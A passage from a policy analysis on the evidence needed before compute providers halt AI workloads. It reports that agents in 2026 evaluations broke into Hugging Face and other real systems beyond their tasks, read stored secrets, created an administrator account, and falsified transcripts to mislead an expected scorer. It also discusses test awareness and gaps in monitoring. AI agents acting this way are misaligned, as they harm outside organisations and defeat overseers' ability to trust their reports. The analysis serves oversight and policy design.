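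A compute provider could face the same difficulty with a customer who truthfully says it is running a security test, because the agents may still have gone beyond what the customer intended.

The alert on 19 July led to a halt, but responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI had shut down the known jobs using the research model's family by 23 July, but found and stopped another version on 29 July.

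OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. The companies had been in touch since 17 July, but they identified the source only when they compared these fairly mundane details three days later. If victims had an agreed way to send such details to compute providers, a match might take hours.

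Hugging Face quickly learned a lot about what had happened but much less about who was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort alerts, flagged the compromise. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours rather than days. It had to run an open-weight model on its own machines because commercial models refused to process the attack data. A provider that plans to use AI for forensics should therefore check beforehand that its model will process such data.

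By 16 July, Hugging Face had correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack. But it supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses suggest that someone had directed the agents at Hugging Face, but nobody had. A victim's evidence can show that software acted autonomously without showing whether anyone told it to attack.

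The public learned the details slowly. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had published only seven more bullet points alongside Hugging Face's fuller, 23-page report. OpenAI published its own detailed account in August.

If OpenAI had been running this test on rented machines, the provider might have noticed very little. Connections to Hugging Face would not stand out, because AI jobs routinely download models and datasets from it. The agents also sent some of their traffic through ordinary public web services. One private dataset they took was 731 megabytes, which is a trivial amount for an AI cluster. The provider might have caught the burst of administrative requests on 19 July, but by then the break-in at Hugging Face was over. With a job like this, a provider would probably have learned of the break-in only when the victim reported it. The worked case is easier to detect,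 because its agents contact dozens of unrelated organisations directly.

### How Anthropic found its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Rescana, a security company, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts and halted all its hacking tests the same day, before it had confirmed any incidents. It confirmed three on 24 July and sent out notices on 27 July. It made the incidents public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

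According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of the 141,006 test runs searched were affected, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, checking a few hundred transcripts would probably have turned up nothing.

Even this search missed an incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI agents the company used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion in that set, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

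The company that built the model and held the transcripts took about seven months to find one of the model's intrusions. A developer may therefore be honest but wrong when it tells a compute provider that its model has never done anything like this.

### What logs and transcripts can settle in days

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, describes an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident that gives some idea of what forensic work can achieve. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

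They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. This is strong evidence that they were acting without instructions, as the forensic report in the worked case also finds on day 3. The evidence came from reading the agents' reasoning, so a provider could not have obtained it from network records.

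The investigation's datasets missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. The transcripts were so long that the team had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, and it spent about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The agents under investigation also looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read them. They falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated.

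Investigators in the worked case should therefore compare the customer's logs with records that the agents could not change, such as the provider's own flow records.

Motives are harder to establish than actions. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' belief that Hugging Face might hold data and solutions for their tasks. The explanations overlap, but agents trying to tamper with their own scoring might attack any system involved in it, whereas agents looking for answers might stop once they had them.

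Three days is thus an optimistic but possible timetable for the forensic report in the worked case if the customer cooperates, which it has good reason to do if it wants its service back. The developer may have little to contribute if the customer is running a downloaded copy of the model, because the developer would have no logs of that copy. Investigators can examine what was in memory if the provider pauses the job and saves its state, but cutting the power destroys that evidence.

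### How far evaluations depend on the setup

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do. If a model breaks into a test network, evaluators know that it has the ability. If it fails, they know less, because better tools or more attempts might have helped, or the model might have held back. Sometimes evaluators get no usable result. In June 2026, METR was unable to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work autonomously on software tasks.

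Alignment evaluations must be repeated many times, because a model may misbehave in only some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

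If each run independently has a 9 in 43 chance of going wrong, there is a 79 percent chance that one run looks clean and about a 31 percent chance that five in a row do. Evaluators need 13 runs to bring the chance that all of them look clean below 5 percent. For behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, they would need about 3,000 runs to reach the same threshold. A careful evaluation might miss behaviour this rare, even though a customer with thousands of agents could see it every day.

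The test setup can affect the result even more than the number of runs. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, replacing the sparse instructions OpenAI uses for research with the instructions and software from its coding product could cut the rate to less than 1 percent of its original level. With a reduction that large, behaviour that appeared in 20 of 100 runs under the research setup would appear in fewer than 1 in 500 under the product setup. Evaluators studying the customer's model in the worked case would therefore need the customer's exact instructions and tools, and their result would apply only until the customer changed them.

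METR found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Testing one copy of the model in isolation would have missed this. OpenAI attributes this behavior to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, and an evaluator would have to think of that combination before testing it.

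Models may also behave differently when they believe they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common, and its models' hidden abilities stronger, than the company believes. In the July transcripts, for example, the agents expected a scorer to check their results and tried to disguise how they had obtained them.

Test awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's four incidents, the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack systems it would leave alone if it knew they were real. Either way, its behaviour in the test is uncertain evidence of what it would do on the customer's chips.

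Evaluations are also slow, although publication dates make them look slower than they are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed four developers over a period that ended on 16 March, and came out in May. The UK institute reported its incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August, and Anthropic published its full assessment of the model's behaviour eleven weeks later. Some of that time goes into writing and negotiating what to leave out. METR gave OpenAI a first report on the July incident before its second visit, about a week after it began. An emergency evaluation could therefore produce early findings within days, but a decision-maker should expect later work to revise them.

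### Months of study without a firm answer

Expert reviews of Anthropic's models in late 2026 show that much doubt can remain even when there is no emergency. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model having goals or behaviour its developer did not intend) was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

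This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of its report, so more access might have settled the question. METR had much more access, including extensive private data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR published this conclusion on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July.

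The remaining doubt was mostly about what the evidence meant. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain. The public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. A customer or a rival expert who wanted to challenge a suspension based on such evidence would therefore need a confidential hearing to see it.

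These reviews assess the overall risk from a company's models, a much broader question than whether one job should stop. But a law that allowed suspension only on proof that a model is dangerous would require an answer to the broader question, which the evaluators could not settle after months of work with the developer's help. In its risk report, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that strong hidden abilities are "unlikely", but it doesn't claim proof of safety.

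### Why a requirement of proof could not be met in time

Investigators can sometimes prove within hours what a job has done, as with the intrusion in the worked case. They can't prove in that time that the model is dangerous in general, because that would require predicting how it will behave in settings nobody has tested.

The three-week evaluation would not close this gap. Suppose the evaluators rerun the customer's agents 43 times and none of them attacks anything. If the agents misbehaved in nearly 7 percent of runs, there would still be a 5 percent chance of getting that result. If one agent broke into another network, the evaluators would know that the model can do this in their test, but not how often it would happen elsewhere or whether the harm would ever be catastrophic. Under a rule requiring proof of dangerousness, the provider might have to leave the job running throughout the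 evaluation and still lack proof at the end.

Requiring the customer to prove that its model is safe before restarting would fail for the same reason. The customer would face the same untested settings, so a temporary suspension could become permanent.

Under OpenAI's new procedure, its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also thinks its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That monitoring covers the models' reasoning, which a compute provider normally can't see. A provider applying the same rule would therefore have weaker evidence for ruling out a false alarm and would pause harmless jobs more often. Those mistakes would mostly disrupt customers' work, whereas OpenAI's procedure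 pauses its own experiments.

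## Weighing a wrongful halt against a missed one

Lowering the threshold of evidence for a suspension reduces missed halts, which leave a dangerous workload running, but increases wrongful halts, which stop a harmless one. For example, a provider that pauses every job it can't clear within half an hour will stop some attacks that it would have missed by waiting longer, but it will also stop many harmless jobs. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

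### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the workload is dangerous. Let C be the cost of halting it if it is harmless, and B the net harm that a halt averts if it is dangerous, after subtracting the disruption the halt itself causes. The expected benefit of halting is pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C, so the provider should halt when

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

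p > C / (C + B)

If a rightful halt averts nine times as much harm as a wrongful halt causes, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so it would stay the same for a job ten times larger if both harms also grew tenfold.

Lawyers and doctors have used this rule for decades. John Kaplan, a law professor, applied it to trials in 1968. Under his formula, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* sets out, a juror should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is the same as C/(C + B), with Di as C and Dg as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* calculates a threshold of 90 percent if a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, and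 50 percent if the two are equally bad.

In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) gave judges the same rule for preliminary injunctions, which are orders that last until a trial. They closely resemble suspensions because the judge has to act quickly on an incomplete record.

The rule doesn't suit every legal decision. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) argues that when a court punishes past acts, the threshold matters mainly for how people behave beforehand. Deciding whether to permit future conduct is much more like choosing a medical treatment, and the authority should weigh the harm averted against the benefit lost. For instance, a driving examiner should want to be surer about a driver who will carry hazardous substances than about an ordinary one.

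A suspension mostly concerns future conduct, so the rule fits it fairly well. But the prospect of suspension also affects behaviour. Customers who expect frequent halts may give up legitimate security research or move to another provider. Kaplow calls this kind of loss "chilling", and it belongs in C even though it can't be seen in any single case.

C and B also have to include everyone's losses. A wrongful halt destroys the customer's work and a missed one lets the attack harm strangers, while the provider bears little of either loss. A provider that considered only its own interests would probably choose a different threshold, which is a reason for the law to set one.

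### From an alert to a probability

The numbers from here on are illustrative. Suppose 1 workload in 10,000 is dangerous, and the provider's alarm catches 99 percent of those while firing on 0.1 percent of the rest. Even with error rates this low, most of its alerts are false.

Suppose 100 out of a million workloads are dangerous, and an alarm flags 99 of them along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the roughly 1,099 alerts, 99 are real, so a flagged workload has about a 9 percent chance of being dangerous.

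Judging an alarm without accounting for how rare real attacks are is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detection system's performance. A lecture in the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* includes a simpler example. If 1 percent of traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90 percent of the time, about 92 percent of its alarms are false. According to the lecture, staff may end up ignoring such a system or switching it off.

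A second signal can help a lot. Suppose an outside organisation reports an intrusion for 80 percent of the dangerous jobs that the alarm has flagged, but for only 4 percent of the harmless ones. A report is then 20 times as likely if the job is dangerous. This figure is the likelihood ratio, which Kaplow (2024) notes is much more familiar in medicine than in law. Of the 99 dangerous jobs flagged, about 79 also have a report, compared with about 40 of the 1,000 harmless ones. A flagged job with a report therefore has a 79 in 119 chance of being dangerous, or about 66 percent.

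The same calculation is quicker with odds. After the alert, the odds of danger are 99 to 1,000. Multiplying by 20 makes them 1,980 to 1,000, or about 2 to 1.

This works only if the ratio of 20 holds among jobs that have already set off the alarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras pointing at the same spot. If the first has filmed someone who merely looks like the defendant, the second will probably have filmed the same person, so its recording adds no new evidence.

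Network evidence can overlap in the same way. A harmless web crawler that sets off the provider's alarm may well set off alarms at the sites it visits. If 40 percent of harmless flagged jobs also draw a report, rather than 4 percent, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2, and the chance of danger falls from 66 percent to about 17 percent. If the second signal only repeats the first, the chance stays at 9 percent. A victim who has found an intruder's files on its own server provides much more independent evidence than one whose software noticed the same burst of connections.

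### A six-hour pause and a month's halt

Suppose that stopping a dangerous workload prevents $100 million of harm, and that halting a harmless one costs the customer $1 million if the halt lasts six hours and $50 million if it lasts a month.

| | Six-hour pause | Month's halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the job is harmless (C) | $1 million | $50 million |
| Threshold, C/(C + B) | 1/101, about 1% | 50/150, about 33% |
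| Worthwhile after the alert alone (9%)? | Yes | No |
| Worthwhile after both signals (66%)? | Yes | Yes |

After the alert alone, the expected benefit of either halt is 9 percent of $100 million, or $9 million. The expected cost is 91 percent of $1 million, or about $0.9 million, for the pause and about $45 million for the month's halt. So the provider should pause the job, even though it is probably harmless, but not keep it offline for a month.

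Using the same B for both halts favors the pause, because a pause only postpones the attack if the agents resume after six hours. The $100 million figure assumes that the provider uses the time to find out whether the danger is real, and keeps the job stopped if it is. If the pause averted only $5 million of harm, its threshold would be 1/6, or 17 percent, and the alert alone would not justify it.

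### If the feared harm is enormous

Suppose someone claims that the harm at stake is $1 trillion. The threshold for a month's halt then drops to 0.005 percent. Since one workload in 10,000 (0.01 percent) is dangerous, the rule seems to recommend stopping every customer for a month before any alarm has gone off. An official could then justify halting any customer by claiming a large enough harm.

Part of the trouble is that p and B now refer to different events. The 1 in 10,000 covered all dangerous workloads, hardly any of which would cause a trillion-dollar disaster. If one dangerous workload in 10,000 would do so, the average harm rises by $1 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $100 million. B then doubles to $200 million, and the threshold for a month's halt falls from 33 to 20 percent, which is a big change but still requires the provider to have evidence.

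The opposite mistake is to reduce B because the disaster might not happen. If p is already the chance of a disaster, this counts the same doubt twice, and B should be the disaster's full cost. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn doctors about a similar double counting, which occurs when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent.

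Also, B includes only the harm that this halt would avert. If thousands of people have already downloaded the model, stopping one copy may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

These corrections greatly weaken the objection but don't remove it. If a job really had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, and a pause would prevent it, the pause would avert $1 billion of expected harm at a cost of about $1 million. I can't see a good argument against pausing in that case, and Kaplow accepts that the best threshold can be very low when the possible harm is great.

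The main weakness of comparing expected costs is that nobody can estimate tiny probabilities from network traffic. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a pause costing about $1 million breaks even when the chance of disaster is one in a million. At one in a billion, the pause is far from justified, but no engineer could tell the two probabilities apart. The law should therefore require some specific evidence about the workload itself, however large the feared harm.

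Most people have a similar intuition about trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known puzzle in which 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 have paid. A spectator picked at random probably didn't pay, yet it seems wrong to hold that person liable on the statistic alone. A minimum evidence requirement would miss some dangerous workloads that show no outward sign, but general inspections are a better way to find those than halting customers' workloads at random.

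### Whether anyone can estimate these numbers

Judge Swygert, who dissented in Posner's case, doubted that anyone could put numbers on the formula's variables, and noted that the majority had not tried. He feared that lawyers would "dust off their calculators" and that the formula would give judges a false sense of security. Tribe had argued earlier, in *Trial by Mathematics*, that people greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in trials.

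Posner conceded that judges usually can't quantify the factors, and said the formula was meant to show how they relate. Even in the case he was deciding, estimates of the distributor's unsold stock ranged from $10 million to almost $30 million. But a rough estimate may be enough, because the provider only needs to know which side of the threshold it is on. The least certain number in the example is probably the share of workloads that are dangerous, so it is worth trying several values for it.

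| Share of workloads that are dangerous | Chance of danger after the alert | After both signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 17% |

A pause is justified after the alert alone unless fewer than about 1 in 100,000 workloads are dangerous. A month's halt is harder to justify, since even both signals together are not enough if fewer than about 1 in 40,000 workloads are dangerous.

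Planted attacks and follow-up checks can reveal the alarm's error rates. A check that finds nothing also changes the estimated chance of danger. Suppose that 60 percent of dangerous flagged jobs send out unusual amounts of data, compared with 10 percent of harmless ones. If a check finds no such transfer, the likelihood ratio is 40/90, or 0.44, and the chance of danger after both signals falls from 66 to 47 percent.

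This is too much arithmetic for an engineer on a night shift. The formula is more useful to the people who write the rules in advance, because they can test many assumptions and see which ones change the answer.

### When the halt itself endangers people

A hospital or utility may depend on the suspended job. Posner's version of the rule adds third-party harm to whichever side it belongs on. Here that harm counts on both sides, because the hospital loses the service whether or not the job is dangerous.

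Suppose the six-hour pause would do $40 million of harm to patients. C rises from $1 million to $41 million, and B falls from $100 million to $60 million. The threshold rises from 1 percent to 41/101, or about 41 percent. The alert alone no longer justifies the pause, though both signals together still do. A pause that would do more than $100 million of harm to patients would be a mistake even if the provider were certain the job was dangerous.

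This is a good argument against a low threshold for every job, but a better one for choosing a milder step than a halt. Blocking the job's connections to the organisations it seems to be attacking might avert most of the harm and keep the hospital's service running. The provider would have to know about the hospital beforehand. It could ask customers to declare which essential services rely on their jobs, then check with those services, since every customer would have a reason to claim to be essential.

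### Rivals and forgers

If a low threshold makes it easy to stop a job, people will abuse it. Kaplow makes a related point about governments that fabricate evidence against their opponents. A high threshold gives those opponents some protection, but courts can't easily tell which cases are abusive, and setting a high threshold for every case lets real offenders go free.

Criminals already forge emergency data requests, so forged intrusion reports are a realistic worry. The low base rate of danger provides some protection. Without an alert, a report with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the chance of danger from 0.01 percent to only about 0.2 percent, which is too low to justify even the six-hour pause. To succeed, a forger would need to pick a customer whose job had already set off an alert.

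But the likelihood ratio won't stay at 20 if forgers learn that reports can trigger a halt. Suppose fake reports raised the share of harmless flagged jobs that have a report from 4 to 24 percent. The ratio would fall to about 3.3, and the chance of danger given an alert and a report would fall from 66 to 25 percent. The month's halt would no longer be worthwhile. A false-report rate measured before a suspension law took effect would therefore understate the rate afterward.

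### Waiting for better evidence

So far the choice has been between halting and not halting, but a provider can also wait. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a version of the rule for doctors that has two thresholds. A doctor should do nothing if the disease is unlikely enough, treat at once if it is likely enough, and order a test if the probability is in between.

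A compute provider needs time to test, and B shrinks if the agents keep working in the meantime. Suppose the outside organisation's report, if there is one, will arrive within six hours, and letting a dangerous job run until then does $30 million of harm that a later halt can't undo. After the alert, the provider has four main choices.

| Choice after the alert | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 |
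| Halt for a month at once | −$36 million |
| Let the job run for six hours, then halt it for a month if a report arrives | $3.2 million |
| Pause the job for six hours, then halt it for a month if a report arrives | $4.5 million |

Waiting for the report is much better than ordering the month's halt immediately, because it spares 96 percent of harmless customers that halt. Pausing the job while waiting is better still, because it costs about $0.9 million on average but preserves the chance to avert the full $100 million. If six more hours of running did less than about $13 million of harm, the provider would do better to let the job run and watch it.

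Delay also raises the threshold because less harm is left to avert, so a provider that waits for better evidence could still end up with a weaker case for a halt. Once $30 million of the harm has happened, B for a month's halt falls to $70 million and the threshold rises from 33 to 42 percent. If only $25 million were left to avert, the threshold would be 67 percent, and even both signals together would fall just short of it.

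Most of B may also disappear within minutes if the agents are copying the model's weights to an outside server. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes detection useless. Any such policy for AI workloads would need an exception for irreversible transfers.

### What the legal standards would do

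The pause threshold of 1 percent is far below the judges' averages in the two surveys, both for reasonable suspicion (31 and 42 percent) and for probable cause (about 45 and 50 percent). After one alert, the chance of danger is 9 percent. A pause is clearly worthwhile at that level, but the average judge in either survey would apparently not find even reasonable suspicion.

Solving the formula in reverse gives the relative harms that would justify a given standard. A threshold of 50 percent is right only if a wrongful halt does as much harm as a rightful one prevents. A law that required probable cause for a six-hour pause would in effect treat a $1 million interruption and a missed attack as about equally harmful, which makes sense only if the attack is very minor.

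The 33 percent threshold for the month's halt is close to the lower survey's average for reasonable suspicion. Two independent signals give 66 percent, which would satisfy most judges' idea of probable cause but not of "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter civil standard that averaged 73 percent in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*.

No single probability threshold works for both a short pause and a month's halt. If 1 percent were enough for a month's halt, the provider would halt every flagged job for a month, at an expected loss of $36 million per alert. If the law required 33 percent before any halt, the provider would have to let the job run while it waited for a second signal. In the example, waiting costs only about $1.3 million more per alert than pausing, but it would cost the whole $4.5 million if a halt after six hours came too late to prevent any harm.

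A legislature could use the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" for both the pause and the month-long halt only if it changed what the provider must believe. A 9 percent chance that a job is attacking hospitals may be strong evidence of a serious risk, even though it is weak evidence of an attack. The law could therefore permit the pause when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that the job poses a serious risk, but require reasonable grounds to believe that the job is attacking someone for the month-long halt.

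## Standards for a danger that cannot be proved quickly

Lawmakers who require more evidence for a longer halt must also decide what happens if no one finds it. They could raise the threshold during the halt, so that the job resumes unless the provider finds more evidence. They could list events that justify a halt by themselves, or require the customer to show that a restart is safe. They could also let a regulator act provisionally while scientists are still unsure. Other fields use versions of all four approaches, and each has a weakness that another can partly offset.

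### Thresholds that rise during the halt

Under a rising threshold, a provider may pause a job on reasonable suspicion but must let it resume after a fixed period unless the provider has found stronger grounds. The pause gives the provider time to call the apparent victims, compare traffic records and question the customer. Police stops work this way under Terry v. Ohio, where an officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion but needs stronger grounds to make an arrest.

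People can normally contest an order from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and radioactive materials, before it takes effect. But under eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation was wilful. The recipient can then ask a presiding officer to set aside the immediate effect by arguing that the order lacks "adequate evidence" and rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff have five days to respond. The order stays in force meanwhile and, even if the recipient wins, until the Commission itself decides otherwise.

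The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) quotes a definition of adequate evidence as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant)". The agency's staff therefore don't have to show that their allegations are more likely true than not. A separate hearing later decides whether the order should stand.

The NRC requires more than suspicion even to start a halt, so its rule is a better model for continuing a halt than for starting one. A compute provider needs a lower threshold for starting one because its only evidence is often network traffic, whereas the NRC may have investigated for months.

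The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2020) shows that an order can fail the adequate-evidence test. NRC staff alleged that Joseph Shea, an executive at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had deliberately dismissed an employee for raising concerns about a "chilled work environment", where people are afraid to speak up. They banned him from NRC-licensed work for five years, effective immediately. The licensing board called adequate evidence "not an onerous burden" and likened it to probable cause, but still ruled against the staff. The staff had to show that Shea knew his action was prohibited, and they had no direct evidence of that.

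The board might well have upheld the order if the staff had only needed to show that her complaints were part of the reason he dismissed her. A suspension law that required evidence of what an AI system intended would create the same difficulty, because intent is much harder to show than the fact that a job entered someone's network.

The case also shows that a review meant to be quick can run late. The NRC generally expects a decision on immediate effect within 15 days, but Shea waited six weeks after his motion. With a rising threshold, such a delay could leave a customer offline for weeks on evidence meant to justify only hours. A provider could also impose pauses back to back, so that four six-hour pauses would halt work for a full day on suspicion alone.

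The law can deal with both problems by making the pause expire automatically and barring a second pause on the same facts. Delay then hurts whoever wants the halt, so the provider has a good reason to investigate quickly. However, a dangerous job may resume because a victim's security team did not respond in time. If the victim in the worked case had confirmed the intrusion at hour 8, a six-hour pause would have ended two hours too early. A sensible compromise is to let the job resume but keep blocking its connections to the organisations it may be attacking. That would protect the suspected victims without taking the customer's whole service offline, though it wouldn't protect a target that nobody had noticed.

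### Events that justify a halt by themselves

A law could instead list events that justify a halt, such as unauthorised access to an outside system, without requiring anyone to decide whether the model is dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act takes this approach, though some of the incidents it lists require a judgment about the system's goals or intentions. A better list would include only events an outsider can observe.

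A rule settles in advance what the law requires, while a standard leaves much of that to whoever later judges the conduct. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that rules usually cost more to create and standards cost more to interpret and apply, so a rule is more attractive the more often people will use it. If a list of triggers costs $2 million more to write than a general standard but saves $5,000 of expert time on each alert, it pays for itself after 400 alerts. A large cloud company might reach that number quickly, but for a kind of danger that arises once in ten years, a general standard is probably cheaper.

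People are also more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires, which matters for an engineer on a night shift.

Stock exchanges have used triggers of this kind since 1988. A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading when share prices fall by a set amount, and nobody has to find out why they fell or whether the fall is irrational. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges have changed the amount several times.

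| Date | First trigger | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points on the Dow Jones index, then about 12% | Exchanges adopted it after the index fell 22.6% in one day in 1987 |
| October 1997 | 350 points, by then about 4.5% | Trading stopped twice in one day, and the consensus was that neither halt was justified |
| May 2010 | 10% | The index fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes, and trading never stopped |
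| March 2020 | 7% on the broader S&P 500 index | Trading stopped on four days, for 15 minutes each time |

The exchanges halted trading wrongly in 1997, raised the trigger, and then seem to have missed a halt in 2010. The 1997 mistake came partly from setting the trigger as a fixed number of points, which became a smaller percentage of the market as share prices rose. A fall of 4.5 percent was enough to halt trading in 1997, though falls of that size had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. A trigger for AI workloads could become outdated in the same way. Contacting 100 outside organisations in an hour might be suspicious today but normal for a team of agents in two years, so the provider should compare a job with similar recent jobs rather than with a fixed number.

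The 10 percent trigger was not the only cause of the 2010 failure. The rules also allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m., and the crash began at about 2:32, so a fall of slightly more than 10 percent wouldn't have stopped trading either. Some shares fell to a penny while the market as a whole fell by less than 10 percent. US regulators responded with pauses for single stocks, described in *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, a 2010 bulletin for investors. A stock would stop trading if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, even if the rest of the market was calm. A compute provider likewise needs triggers for individual jobs, because an attack by one job may hardly affect the total traffic leaving a data centre.

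The working group concluded that the four trading halts in March 2020 calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges and advisers from trading firms wrote the group's report, so they were partly judging their own system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts. Prices fell further after trading resumed on each of the four days, but quotes became less volatile, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

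Triggers can change the behaviour they are meant to detect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a paper described by MIT Sloan, presents a model in which the mere presence of a circuit breaker generally lowers share prices. Some evidence from China also suggested that investors rushed to sell as prices approached the trigger, though the working group found no such effect in the United States. AI agents, or the people directing them, might instead stay just below a known limit. Lawmakers could publish the kinds of event that justify a halt while letting providers keep their exact alarm settings confidential.

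More fundamentally, a list made today will miss new dangers and stop some harmless jobs. An authorised security test may look exactly like an attack, and a model that has learned to sabotage the software it writes may never set off a network trigger. A more detailed rule is part of the answer. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance, so a list can have exceptions and still be a rule. The exception for security tests could require written permission from the owner of the system being tested, which the customer could produce within minutes.

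A fall of 7 percent is also easier to verify than "unauthorised access", which depends on what the owner allowed. The trigger for unauthorised access could therefore be a signed statement from the owner that it gave no permission, together with matching entries in the provider's traffic records. The owner might be lying or mistaken, but the provider wouldn't have to guess what the owner had allowed. Dangers not on the list would still need a general standard.

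Evidentiary standards don't help if the halt fails in practice. Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system rather than how to stop it. The organisations that distribute US share prices test circuit breakers four times a year. While preparing for a 2019 test, exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening after a day-long halt. A computing provider that regularly practises saving a job's state and restarting it will do less damage when it stops a harmless job, so it can justify acting on weaker evidence.

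### Making the customer show that a restart is safe

The provider usually knows much less about a job than the customer does, which is the main argument for shifting the burden of proof to the customer once the provider has met a low threshold. The job then stays suspended until the customer shows that it is safe to resume.

One precedent is the US Federal Aviation Administration's grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The agency let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned the flight-control software involved in both crashes. Boeing had to fix what had gone wrong and satisfy the regulator, but it didn't have to prove that the aircraft could never crash again. The grounding lasted 20 months, and few companies renting computing power could survive a suspension that long.

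A customer might make its argument through a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Britain was the first to introduce safety cases, and their users now include the car industry, healthcare and managers of high-rise buildings. Safety cases are meant to span a system's life from early development to retirement, so they can be very long. A customer that starts writing one only after a suspension will probably be too late.

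For an AI system, the argument can take several forms:

- An inability case argues that the model can't do the harm.
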